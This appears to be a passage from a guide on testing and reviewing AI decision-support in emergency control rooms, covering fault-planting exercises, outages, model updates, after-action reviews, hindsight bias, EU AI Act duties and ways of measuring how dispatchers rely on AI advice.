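In the AI system, a separate model at each step gave every possible label a confidence score. A second program, trained by rewarding correct choices and penalising wrong ones, then used those scores to pick a label. The 61 human participants saw the original tweets and images without any AI help. They were 30 volunteers, 19 disaster victims and 12 people the researchers call stakeholders in disaster management, recruited through social media and personal contacts.

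Most of the AI's 25-point lead came from the models that read the images and text. Dcruz and colleagues also tested a simple program that always chose the label with the highest score, and it was right 82% of the time. That accounts for about 19 of the 25 points, and the structured decision-making framework added the other six.

The scoring also favoured the software. To simplify the task, the researchers had merged some labels, so "mild damage" in a tweet counted as little or no damage, while "minor damage" in a satellite image counted as major damage. The models learned these conventions from thousands of examples, but participants had only a short practice session and could be marked wrong for correctly judging damage to be slight.

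Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. It reports a perfect score of 5 in 1,736 of 1,809 test sequences, which would put the average above 4.5, but it gives the average as 1.4.

The study suggests that software can sort disaster images into fixed categories better than people with little practice. Its text and image models are fairly old, so current ones might well do better. But nobody in the study ordered an evacuation, decided whether to trust an alert or worked with the AI, and the paper reports no time limit. The study therefore can't show whether a duty officer would make better decisions with such software, or whether the software should make those decisions alone.

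### Planting faults in an exercise

A full exercise is the first stage that can show what staff do when the software is wrong. The exercise team feeds prepared messages into a copy of the normal display and changes some of them. The faults and measures below are a proposal.

| Fault | How to plant it | What to time | What to score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident wrong alert | Show 95% for smoke that is really dust | First check against another source | Whether anyone acted before checking |
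| Missed event | Suppress the alert and let a caller report the fire | First engine sent | Whether the software's silence delayed the response |
| Stale data | Freeze the weather feed but keep the forecast on the screen | First person to notice | Whether staff corrected the data or ignored the forecast |
| Outage | Disconnect the display without warning | Switch to the manual procedure | Which tasks nobody took over |
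| Late cancellation | Hold back the cancellation from one recipient | Last recipient to learn of it | Who rang that person, and why |

Staff in an exercise should know that the software may be wrong, but not when it will be. Most of its output should still be right, because if half the alerts are false, people learn to reject them all. Reviewers should count how often staff rejected correct advice as well as how often they followed wrong advice, since otherwise staff who reject every alert will appear to have good judgement.

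Exercises should use pictures and reports as poor as those in a real emergency, because clear ones test very little. *Learning-enabled collaborative intelligence in search and rescue robotics*, a survey of rescue robots, notes that systems that do well in controlled settings often perform worse with poor visibility, noisy sensors and unclear signs of survivors.

It also helps to run the same incident with two crews and plant the fault for only one. If the crew with the stale forecast orders the evacuation sixteen minutes later than the other, some of the delay may be due to the fault and some to differences between the crews. Giving the other crew the fault in a second incident helps to separate the two effects.

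### Forty minutes in the invented town

This exercise uses the town's protocol, which sets a 12% threshold for evacuating before a drone report arrives. The drone report is right nine times in ten. The fire starts 9 km away and moves at 3 km an hour, so it would reach the town at about 13:00. The town needs two hours to clear, so the last safe time to order an evacuation is about 11:00.

| Time | What the exercise team does | A good response | What to record |
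|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Sends a smoke alert and a caller's report | Dispatcher sends engines | Time to dispatch |
| 10:04 | As the first crew, reports a fire 9 km upwind and a strong new wind | Duty officer puts buses on standby | Time to standby |
| 10:06 | Shows a 1% forecast based on 08:00 weather | She notices the old reading, enters the new wind and reruns the model | What made her notice |
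| 10:10 | Shows a 20% forecast, with the drone due at 10:40 | She rings the sheriff | Time to the call |
| 10:11 | Has the sheriff not answer | By 10:13 she rings his deputy, who orders the evacuation | Time to the order |
| 10:16 | Cuts the connection, leaving the old forecast on the screen | Someone marks it out of date and uses the paper map and radio | Time until someone notices |
| 10:24 | Restores the connection and sends a 95% smoke alert for the road out of town | Dispatcher checks another camera or asks a patrol | Whether the buses stop |
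| 10:28 | As the patrol, reports dust, then holds back the cancellation from the bus coordinator | The officer sees that he hasn't confirmed and rings him | Time until he knows |
| 10:40 | Ends the exercise | Everyone confirms that it is over | Anyone still acting on it |

If the officer doesn't notice the old weather reading at 10:06, the team can give her a second clue at 10:12, when the commander reports embers landing ahead of the fire. The protocol also limits the harm, because the confirmed fire puts the buses on standby and crossing the 6 km line, just after 11:00, triggers the evacuation, whatever the forecast. The town would still lose about fifty minutes of its head start because of the stale forecast, and almost all its margin for blocked roads.

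Four faults in a forty-minute exercise is a lot. If a crew is still confused by a stale forecast when the connection fails, its response to the outage is hard to interpret. A first exercise should probably contain one or two faults, and the team should agree on a phrase that stops the exercise if a real emergency comes in.

### When the connection or the support fails

An outage is worth a separate exercise because most products depend on a connection. Jensen and colleagues found that 78% of the products in their US survey need a continuous connection, 11% can tolerate brief interruptions, and only 10% work fully offline. Fires, floods and storms can cut the power and data lines that these connections rely on.

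A backup internet line won't prevent every outage, because most of these products run on the vendor's servers, which can fail or become overloaded while the control room's connection is working. About one in five also needs another product to function, so it can stop working if that product fails.

Jensen and colleagues suggest asking companies what uptime they guarantee, whether their servers are spread over different regions, and what customers can do if the servers fail during an incident. A guarantee of 99.9% uptime still allows almost nine hours of failure a year, which could all happen during the same storm.

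Technical help may also be hard to get. Jensen and colleagues report that 68% of the companies don't publicly advertise round-the-clock technical assistance. That figure includes about 9% for which they couldn't determine whether it was advertised, and some companies may offer it by contract without advertising it. A service can test this by calling the support line at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can fix a fault.

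An outage exercise should include both a ten-minute failure and one that lasts a whole shift. In a ten-minute failure, the main danger is that staff trust a frozen screen. During the longer one, they have to hand over to people who never saw the software working that day. The exercise should also test reconnection, because alerts held on a server may all arrive at once and look new. Each alert should show when the software detected the threat as well as when the message arrived.

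### Working without the software

Manual fallback is the procedure staff follow when the software is unavailable. For the town, it could use a paper map marked with the trigger lines, a printed phone list and a radio. Someone must have the authority to declare the software unusable, or staff may use up the decision window trying to restart it.

Staff using the fallback often can't do everything the system did. Nobody can watch fifty cameras for weapons as closely as the detector did, so under the plan the operator might watch the five main entrances and ask staff at the others to report by phone. This leaves gaps, and the people responsible for the building should know about them beforehand.

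Staff also have to be able to do the work. Betzsold and colleagues report that participants in the PNNL exercises worried about overreliance and about technology failing while emergency operations have to continue. Participants also wanted regular practice with the software. These comments don't measure whether people lose skill by using AI, and how fast dispatchers or duty officers might lose it remains uncertain.

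To find out whether staff lose skill once they rely on AI, a service should record their accuracy during shadow mode, while they still work without its advice. Later, it can test them without AI and see whether they do worse, using recorded calls to avoid withholding help from real patients. Detecting a fall from 90% to 80% in the share of cardiac arrests that dispatchers recognise takes about 200 recorded arrests in each round of testing, or ten each for twenty dispatchers, mixed in with ordinary calls. If scores fall, the service can schedule regular practice without the software and test again.

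### After a model update

An update can make earlier test results out of date, because the new version may make different mistakes. Suppose the old version flags 850 of 1,000 recorded cardiac arrests and the new one flags 870. The new version may catch 60 that the old one missed, but miss 40 that the old one caught. If those 40 are mostly calls in a language that many local people speak, the service may not want the update even though the total has improved. The service should compare the two versions call by call, on a stored set of incidents that the company hasn't seen.

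The scores may also shift. If the new version scores everything slightly higher, the same alert threshold could produce twice as many alerts, so the service should recheck both the calibration and the number of alerts.

How much testing to repeat depends on the size of the change. For a minor correction, a replay may be enough. A new model should run in shadow mode beside the old one for some weeks, and a short exercise should follow if its alerts look or behave differently. The PNNL participants also wanted extra training after major updates. A new camera network or dispatch system should lead to the same checks.

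With cloud software, the supplier can change the model without the control room noticing. The contract should require advance notice, a version number on every alert and access to the old version until testing is finished. If the supplier refuses to keep an old version running for one small customer, the emergency service could replay a fixed set of fifty incidents every week and look for changes in the output, although that would catch a faulty update only after it had gone live.

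## Reviewing a single incident

A service that has tested its software, staff and written procedure will still have incidents that go wrong. An after-action review is a structured discussion, held after an incident or exercise, of what people expected, what happened, why, and what should change. If staff had an AI assessment, reviewers need to know what the software produced, what staff already thought, and how they weighed the two in reaching a decision.

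Suppose the invented fire went badly. The sheriff answered the duty officer's call at 14:49 and heard her estimate of 25% and the software's estimate of 10%. At 14:54 he chose to wait for the drone. At 15:10 it reported reassuring news, that the main fire seemed to be passing north of the town. At 15:32 a driver told the dispatcher that the fire was on the town side of Mill Road, where the wind had carried embers. The duty officer saw this in the dispatch log at 15:44 and called the sheriff, who ordered the evacuation at 15:46. Clearing the town took two hours, as planned, but the fire reached the first houses at 17:32. Two people were seriously burned on the road out during the last fourteen minutes of the evacuation.

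### The records reviewers need

| Record | Question it answers | How to capture it |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received | What information did the software have? | Automatic copy with arrival times |
| Model version and settings | Can reviewers run the same software again? | Automatic, on every output |
| Score and threshold in force | Which action did the protocol call for? | Automatic, with the name of whoever approved the threshold |
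| What the screen showed | What could the person see, and when? | Saved image whenever an alert appears or changes |
| Initial assessment | What did the person think before seeing the AI's assessment? | One keypress or a spoken sentence |
| Each override and its reason | Why did the person act against the AI's assessment? | One keypress, with details later |
| Clock times | Who knew what, and when? | One time source for all systems |
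| Receipt of cancellations | Who still believed the alert, and until when? | A confirm button, or a note of the phone call |

The first three items on this proposed list let reviewers repeat the software's calculation, but that may not work for a language model, which can give different answers to the same question. The system should therefore also store the exact text it displayed. It should keep the inputs and scores even when it raises no alert, so that reviewers can examine missed events.

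Only the initial assessment and the reason for an override need any effort from the responder. Most control rooms already record their phone and radio lines, so the duty officer can record her assessment by saying "I make it 25%, the wind is getting up" during a call she has to make anyway. For an override, the screen could offer three or four reasons, such as "new information" or "data looks wrong", but it should never make her pick one before she can act. She can add details that evening, but the log should show when she wrote them, because by then she knows how the incident ended.

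Even one keypress can slow an emergency call. A service could run the same recorded calls with and without the keypress, and drop it for suspected cardiac arrests if it delays the ambulance.

Clocks need checking before an incident. If the dispatch system's clock runs three minutes slow, the driver's 15:32 call appears in the log at 15:29, and the duty officer seems to have missed it for fifteen minutes rather than twelve. Reviewers also need ordinary paperwork, such as the training attendance records that were missing in the Kenwood inquiry.

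### From the first debrief to the changes

The Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program (HSEEP) gives American agencies a common format for reviews. Each review produces a report with an improvement plan, which FEMA describes as a record of strengths, areas for improvement and corrective actions. HSEEP is written for exercises, but its steps also suit real incidents. Its template, *After-Action Report/Improvement Plan* (2013), allows users to add sections, so an agency could add one on the AI.

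**Immediate debrief.** The first discussion, which Americans call a hot wash, takes place as soon as the event ends. FEMA's *Hot Wash* recommends using an experienced facilitator who can keep the discussion brief and constructive, and collecting feedback forms for the later report. Someone should save the logs before the discussion starts. It would also be sensible to have everyone write down what they remember before anyone speaks, since the first account could influence the others.

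The reviewers then build a timeline of events, starting with the automatic records and adding people's accounts where the records have gaps. They should mark uncertain entries. Early explanations can be incomplete. For example, USGS's account of the false Nevada earthquake alert changed over several weeks.

**What each person could know.** A single timeline makes everything look as if it was available to everyone. Separate columns correct this:

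| Time | Dispatcher | Duty officer | Sheriff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:54 | Fire west of Mill Road | Her 25%, the software's 10% | Both figures, by phone |
| 15:12 | No news of the drone | Drone report is reassuring | The same, from the duty officer |
| 15:32 | Fire on the town side of Mill Road | Still relying on the drone | Still relying on the drone |
| 15:44 | No change | Reads about Mill Road in the log | Still relying on the drone |
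| 15:46 | Hears the evacuation order | Has told the sheriff | Orders the evacuation |

**Comparison with the protocol.** Under the protocol, a fire crossing the Mill Road line triggers an evacuation, which the duty officer may order herself. Of the fourteen minutes lost, twelve passed before she knew the fire had crossed the line, and she lost the other two by ringing the sheriff first. The reviewers should also ask whether the protocol was right, since an officer can follow a bad protocol correctly.

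Police, fire and ambulance services in Britain share a doctrine known as JESIP, set out in *Joint Doctrine Edition 3* (2022) and updated as edition 3.1 in 2024. Its decision model has responders gather information, assess the risk, consider their powers and policies, identify options, then act and review. Reviewers can ask how each step was carried out. Here, the first step failed because information that one service held didn't reach the person who needed it.

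**Causes.** The dispatcher entered the driver's report correctly. But the trigger line was marked only on the duty officer's map, so she took the report for one more about a fire she already knew about. Reviewers can test a suspected cause by asking what would have happened without it. If the order had gone out at 15:32, the town would have been empty when the fire arrived. If the software had forecast 15% instead of 10%, the sheriff would probably have evacuated at 14:54, but that doesn't prove the 10% was wrong. One fire in ten with that forecast should reach the town, so reviewers need many incidents to judge whether such forecasts are accurate.

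HSEEP's improvement plan lists each corrective action with the organisation responsible, a contact person, and start and completion dates. "Improve communication" would be too vague an entry. A better one would make the dispatch manager responsible for adding the trigger lines to the dispatch map by 1 March, so that any report from beyond a line rings the duty officer's phone. In April, an exercise team would submit a test report from beyond a line and measure how long the phone takes to ring.

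Reviews often fail at the follow-up. JESIP's *What is Joint Organisational Learning?* acknowledges that services have frequently identified problems without successfully acting on them. It also warns that inquests and public inquiries scrutinise earlier lessons and expect services to prove that they identified and shared them. A report that lists an unfixed fault can therefore count against a service later, which may tempt the service to write a vaguer report.

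### Hindsight and outcome bias

Hindsight bias will make it hard for anyone who knows about the burns to judge the sheriff's decision to wait. This bias is the tendency to think a known outcome was more predictable than it was.

Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated it in *Hindsight Is Not Equal to Foresight* (1975). In the first experiment, students read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and estimated the probability of four possible endings. Some weren't told how the war ended, and the others were told that one of the four endings, which varied by group, had happened. Students who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, and those told that the British had won gave it about 57%. In further experiments, people who were told an ending tried to answer as they would have without knowing it, or to estimate what others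 who didn't know it would have said. They still rated the reported ending as too likely. A reviewer who asks what the sheriff should have expected at 14:54 faces much the same task.

Outcome bias is a different error, which affects how people judge the quality of a decision even when they know the probabilities. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), Jonathan Baron and John Hershey gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles. In one, a doctor went ahead with a heart operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve this patient's pain and probably lengthen his life. The students rated the doctor's thinking higher when the patient survived than when he died, although the information about the decision was the same. Most of those who were asked agreed that the outcome shouldn't count.

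Experienced professionals also judge decisions more harshly when the outcome is worse. In *Effect of Outcome on Physician Judgments of Appropriateness of Care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991), 112 anaesthetists reviewed 21 cases in which patients had come to harm. Each case had two versions, identical except that the harm was temporary in one and permanent in the other. The share of reviewers who rated the care appropriate was 31 percentage points lower when the harm was permanent. The study comes from medicine, but the reviewers' task closely resembles incident review in an emergency service.

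The obvious remedy is to have people judge the decision before they learn the outcome. The service would give the file as it stood at 14:54 to a few duty officers from elsewhere, and ask them what they would do and how likely they think the fire is to reach the town. They would then get the 15:10 report and answer again before learning what happened.

Such a panel might still find fault with some decisions. Suppose the sheriff's recorded reason for waiting was that the drone would be there in sixteen minutes. On the figures used earlier, waiting made sense only if the software's forecast was more than five times as likely to be right as the duty officer's, and the drone's arrival time has no bearing on that. The panel might well call this a weak decision without knowing about the burns. But leaving residents in place after 15:10 was reasonable. If the drone is right nine times in ten, its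 all-clear cut the risk from 10% to about 1%, or from 25% to under 4%, both below the 5% threshold.

Keeping the outcome from the panel is difficult. Outside reviewers will guess the ending if they receive only files from disasters, so the service has to mix in incidents that ended well. Those incidents are worth reviewing anyway, because a decision can be just as bad when luck prevents any harm. A service would learn little about its evacuations if it reviewed only those that came too late. For a fire that was on the national news, it may be impossible to find suitable reviewers who don't already know the outcome.

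Reviewers who already know the outcome can consider why it might have been different. *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias* (1988), by Arkes, Faust and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 194 neuropsychologists estimated the probability of three diagnoses. Among those told the correct diagnosis, fewer showed hindsight bias if they first had to write a reason why each of the three might be right. Despite the paper's title, the bias became less common but didn't disappear. Reviewers of the fire could likewise write down why it might have missed the town.

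The outcome still matters for working out what to fix. Here it revealed that the drone report covered the main fire but not the embers ahead of it. The service needs to fix that, even if it was reasonable to trust the report at the time.

### Do reviews improve performance?

Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, suggest that debriefs improve performance. *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013), by Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli, combined 46 samples with 2,136 people and found an average effect of 0.67 standard deviations (d = 0.67). The standard deviation measures how much people's results vary. If results follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, the average person who had a debrief did better than about 75% of those who didn't. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli describe this as an improvement of roughly 25%, which seems to refer to the move from the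 50th to the 75th percentile and does not mean that people made 25% fewer mistakes.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of the After-Action Review* (Keiser and Arthur, 2021) pooled 61 studies and found an effect size of 0.79. The two analyses share some studies, so the second isn't fully independent confirmation.

These are large effects for an hour's discussion. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli found similar effects in medical and non-medical settings, and in both simulated and real work. Their results also suggest that a facilitator and a clear structure may help, which supports FEMA's advice.

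But the studies mostly measured how well people did a task that they soon repeated, often in training. A dispatcher who handles a suspected cardiac arrest every few days can likewise use what she learned, but a duty officer may not see another fire heading for a town for ten years, and by then someone else may have the job. For rare events, the written changes probably matter more than the discussion, and the meta-analyses don't test whether those changes prevent later harm. They also don't isolate reviews of decisions made with AI, where the participants may have no way of knowing why the software went wrong.

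### Who is responsible for a joint decision?

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish describes how people blame the nearest human operator for failures of a system that the operator barely controlled. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her examples is the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, which many accounts blamed on operator error. Operators thought a valve had closed because of a light on the control panel, but the light showed only whether the system had signalled the valve to close.

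A more recent case shows why the argument is difficult. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The safety driver had been looking at her phone. The car's software had detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates US transport accidents, named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber's weak risk assessment and its poor supervision of drivers, whose attention tends to lapse when a car mostly drives itself. Prosecutors didn't charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

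She did do something wrong, so she is not only a scapegoat. But a company that pays someone to watch a machine that rarely fails can predict that the person will sometimes stop watching. The same applies to a dispatcher who ignores a real cardiac arrest alert after dozens of false ones. The dispatcher is the "human in the loop" and her name is on the override, but if the review ends there, the next dispatcher will have the same detector and the same false alarms.

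Blame-free learning is the usual answer. Under the international rules for aviation accident investigation, the purpose is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame. People are more likely to report mistakes if they don't expect punishment, and a service can't fix problems it doesn't know about. Most versions of this approach still punish recklessness and deliberate harm. To distinguish these from ordinary error, the psychologist James Reason recommends a substitution test in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997), in which reviewers ask whether someone else with similar training would have done the same in that situation. The outside panel can answer this directly. If six out of ten duty officers would also have waited for the drone, replacing the sheriff would do little to protect the town.

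The two people burned on the road have good reasons to object to a closed meeting that assigns no fault. They may need compensation, and they may want to know who decided that the town should wait. The meeting can look like a cover-up to them, and sometimes it will be one. Staff have an interest in excusing each other, and saying "the system failed" can leave nobody responsible.

The service can respect both claims by separating the facts from the staff's candid statements. It gives the logs, the timeline and the findings to the people harmed and to any court or disciplinary hearing, and keeps what staff said in the debrief within the safety review. It must not promise staff more confidentiality than the law allows, since a court may be able to order it to hand over the statements. It also shouldn't wait for the review before helping the people harmed or apologising to them.

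### When someone else set the threshold

The duty officer didn't choose the 5% threshold. Elected officials may have approved it, an analyst may have checked the calibration, and the supplier may have set the score at which the software raises an alert. Reviewers should judge each on the part they controlled.

Suppose a manager had raised the smoke detector's alert threshold a month earlier to cut false alarms, and the detector then missed a real fire. The dispatcher had no alert to act on, so the reviewers should ask the manager whether she had an estimate of how many real fires the new setting would miss, and who else agreed to it. Here too, they should try to keep the outcome out of their judgement, because a threshold that misses one fire in fifty will eventually miss one, even if it was a sensible choice.

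Following a threshold isn't a complete defence for the officer either. The town's protocol lets her act before the trigger, so if she had seen embers landing at 15:20 and waited for the forecast to change, reviewers could fairly ask why. But if a service disciplines people who depart from the protocol and also people who follow it when the outcome is bad, staff will learn to protect themselves rather than the public. Officials can prevent some of this by signing and dating the threshold and recording their reasons, because without that record everyone involved can blame someone else.

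### What the EU AI Act requires

In the European Union, some of these records and reports will be legal duties for systems in the AI Act's high-risk category. The European Commission's *Essential Services* gives examples that help show which emergency software belongs in it:

| Status | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-risk | Software that listens to calls and helps the call-taker spot life-threatening emergencies; wildfire software that sends crews or clearly recommends where to put them |
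| In the category but exempt | Software that interprets weather risks before a probable emergency, if analysts and the commander confirm how to use the results |
| Outside the category | Transcription that picks out keywords without classifying the call; fire-spread forecasts with no link to dispatch |

A cardiac arrest detector like Copenhagen's would apparently be high-risk, even though it only informs the dispatcher. The town's forecast would probably not be high-risk as long as it gives only a probability and an arrival time. If an update made it recommend where to send engines, it would probably become high-risk.

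**Logging.** High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically. Providers, the companies that supply the systems, must keep the logs they control, according to Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, an unofficial copy of the law. Deployers, here the services that use the systems, must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 26*. Six months is short because an inquest or lawsuit can easily start later. With cloud software, the supplier may hold all the logs, so the service needs a contract that gives it a copy. Automatic logs also won't include the dispatcher's initial assessment or her reason for an override unless someone designs the system to record them.

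**Human oversight.** Providers must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when they are relying on it too much, disregard its output and stop the system. Services must assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A review looks at whether those people could exercise oversight in practice. A dispatcher who had the right to override an alert but only four seconds to do so had little real control.

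**Serious incidents.** The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a death or serious harm to health that a system's failure causes directly or indirectly. "Indirectly" can cover a joint decision in which software misled a dispatcher and she sent no ambulance. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider must report to the national authority as soon as it establishes a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally no later than 15 days after the provider or the service becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

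A full review usually takes longer, so the law allows an incomplete first report. USGS, for example, needed nearly six weeks to publish its fullest account of the Nevada alert. After the first report, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later study of the causes, even on the night of the fire.

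The service has its own duty to inform the provider and the authorities of a serious incident. If it can't reach the provider, the reporting rules apply to the service itself. These duties don't cover sensitive operational data held by law enforcement. If the company that built the dispatch system also developed the general-purpose model behind it, its report generally goes to the EU's AI Office instead of a national authority.

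*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the European Union's July 2026 amendment to the Act, postponed the logging, oversight and deployer duties for emergency-call and dispatch systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards were late. If the first unit of a model was on the EU market before that date, the provider can keep selling the model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A public control room could therefore have a serious incident in 2029 with software that wasn't legally required to keep a log. It would be safer to make record-keeping a contract requirement now.

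The start date for incident reports is less clear. The amendment didn't postpone Article 73, so it applies from the general starting date of 2 August 2026. But the amendment did postpone the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and Article 73 covers only high-risk systems. A provider could therefore argue that it has nothing to report before December 2027, or later still for an existing product. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) predates the amendment, so it couldn't address this gap. A service that wants the supplier's account of an incident in the meantime should require that in the contract too, with the same 15-day and 10-day limits.

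## Measuring joint decisions across many incidents

The review of the hypothetical fire can't show whether staff should override the software more or less often, because even a sheriff who always chose the better forecast would sometimes lose houses.

To judge its joint decisions, meaning the final decisions of people who had an AI assessment available, a service has to score ordinary cases as well as disasters. Disasters are a biased sample, however many the service reviews. In Copenhagen, only about 3.4% of the disputed alerts were for real cardiac arrests. An inquiry into deaths would look at those and miss the rest, where the dispatcher was right and nothing prompted an investigation. It would also miss cases where a dispatcher wrongly dismissed an alert but the patient lived because a neighbour started CPR.

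### Two rates from 200 cases

In this invented example, a control room logs 200 reports of smoke. For each report, the dispatcher records whether she thinks there is a fire, sees the software's answer, and then decides whether to send an engine. Someone later establishes whether there was a fire.

| Initial assessment | Software's assessment | Final decision | Cases | What the dispatcher did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
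| Right | Right | Right | 140 | Kept the shared answer |
| Right | Right | Wrong | 0 | Abandoned a correct shared answer |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 12 | Kept her own correct answer |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 8 | Switched to the software's wrong answer |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 15 | Switched to the software's correct answer |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 15 | Kept her own wrong answer |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 0 | Found the right answer another way |
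| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | Kept the shared wrong answer |

The final decision was right in 167 cases, or 83.5%. The dispatchers' initial assessments were right in 80% of cases and the software's in 85%. Always choosing the right assessment when the two differed would have raised accuracy to 95%. The software therefore improved the dispatchers' accuracy by 3.5 percentage points out of a possible 15.

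Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, propose two rates for measuring how well people use advice. For these dispatchers, they are:

correct switching = switches to a correct AI ÷ cases where only the AI was right = 15 ÷ 30 = 50%

correct holding = correct answers kept ÷ cases where only the human was right = 12 ÷ 20 = 60%

Both rates leave out the 150 cases in which the dispatcher and the software agreed from the start. If her assessment and the software's both indicate a fire and she sends an engine, nobody can tell which one she relied on.

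Neither rate means much without the other, because a dispatcher who ignored the software would score 100% for holding and 0% for switching. The important comparison is between how often dispatchers switch when the software is right and how often they switch when it is wrong. Here the difference was small. They switched in 50% of the cases where only the software was right and in 40% of those where only they were. If they had chosen at random which 23 of the 50 disagreements to switch in, they would have been right in about 25 on average, compared with the actual 27.

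*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) distinguishes between two kinds of loss. One comes from relying on an AI too much or too little, and the other from failing to tell its good advice from its bad. The distinction helps a service choose a remedy. If the dispatchers had followed the software in all 50 disagreements, they would have been right in 30, three more than they actually were. Telling good advice from bad could have made them right in up to 23 more. A second camera that helps them check the smoke is therefore more promising than training that encourages them to trust the software.

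Schemmer and colleagues tested the rates on about 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The researchers chose reviews on which the AI was right exactly half the time. People who saw only the AI's answer had a correct-switching rate of 30% and a correct-holding rate of 72%. They therefore switched 28% of the time when the AI was wrong, about as often as when it was right. They seem to have been generally reluctant to change their answers, although Schemmer and colleagues take the 72% as a sign that they could recognise wrong advice. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, correct switching rose to 39%, while correct holding hardly changed.

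Researchers count overreliance differently, so published figures need careful reading. Under the broad definition in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), the dispatchers overrelied in 18 of the 30 cases where the software was wrong, or 60%. Schemmer's measure counts only the cases where the dispatcher started with the right answer, which gives 8 of 20, or 40%. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also reports how often people switch in all disagreements, whether the software is right or wrong, which here is 46%.

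### When nobody recorded the initial assessment

Many services will log the software's output and the final decision, but not what the dispatcher thought beforehand. Dispatchers who started out wrong accepted correct advice only half the time, but the acceptance rate calculated from such a log would be 91%, because final decisions were right in 155 of the 170 cases where the software was right. Dispatchers would also appear to resist wrong advice only 40% of the time, because the log would include the ten cases in which they had made the same mistake themselves.

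Asking dispatchers afterwards for their initial assessment is a poor substitute for recording it at the time, because hindsight can bias their answers. A service that can't ask for an initial assessment on every call could ask on a random one in ten. Collecting the same number of cases would take ten times as long, but the random sample would give usable estimates of the rates across all calls.

Past use of the software can affect even a recorded initial assessment. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version of the AI had been trained on data with too many dengue cases. The researchers noticed that repeated use of an AI could change the answers people gave before seeing its advice. Similarly, a dispatcher who works for a year with a smoke detector that raises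 too many alarms may start to mistake dust clouds for fires. Her initial assessments would then agree with the software more often, and its influence on her would look smaller than it was. Assessments from shadow mode give a cleaner baseline, though it becomes dated as staff and conditions change.

### Weighing errors by harm and delay

So far, every error has counted the same, but failing to send an engine to a fire is usually much worse than sending one to a dust cloud. Suppose 60 of the 200 reports were real fires and the errors were split as shown below. The last three columns show the total harm, counting each engine sent needlessly as 1 and each missed fire as 1, 5 or 20.

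| Who decides | Missed fires | Needless engines | Missed fire = 1 | Missed fire = 5 | Missed fire = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher alone | 10 | 30 | 40 | 80 | 230 |
| Software alone | 18 | 12 | 30 | 102 | 372 |
| Joint decision | 11 | 22 | 33 | 77 | 242 |
| Engine goes if either reports a fire | 4 | 36 | 40 | 56 | 116 |

The software alone does best if all errors count equally, but worst if a missed fire counts as much as five engines sent needlessly. At that weight, the joint decision does better than the dispatcher alone, but at a weight of 20 it does worse. Sending an engine if either the dispatcher or the software reports a fire does best at both weights, although it makes as many errors in total as the dispatcher alone.

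Officials can settle on a rule without agreeing on an exact weight. Sending an engine on either report does the least harm at any weight above 2, so the same rule suits officials who weight a missed fire at 10 and those who weight it at 50. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) takes the same approach and provides a statistical test for it. The test finds the weights at which the data clearly favour people with AI advice, clearly favour people without it, or are inconclusive. The bottom row of the table is only calculated from recorded answers, though, and dispatchers may look less carefully if they know that the software can send an engine anyway.

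Delay can also change the ranking, but Swaroop and colleagues point out that most research on AI advice measures only accuracy. At a weight of 5, the joint decision's total harm is 77, against 80 for the dispatcher alone. Suppose that comparing the two answers takes half a minute, and that this delay at a real fire does a tenth as much harm as a needless engine. The joint decision catches 49 of the fires, so the delay would add about 5 and bring its total to 82, slightly worse than the dispatcher alone. Timing can also favour the joint decision, because some software recognises a threat before the dispatcher does.

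The breakdown also shows how reviewing only missed fires can mislead. In five of the 11 missed fires, the dispatcher gave up a correct assessment for the software's wrong one. In two, the dispatcher rejected correct advice, and in the other four both were wrong. Reviewers who saw only these cases would probably tell staff to trust the software less. Across all 200 cases, however, dispatchers rejected correct advice 15 times and accepted wrong advice 8 times. In most of those rejections, they sent an engine to something harmless. With missed fires given a weight of 5, accepting wrong advice still did slightly more harm, 28 against 23, but the reviewers couldn't know that without the other cases.

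### What experiments have found on average

The invented dispatchers did better with the software than without it, but not as well as the software alone. The same pattern is common in real experiments. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

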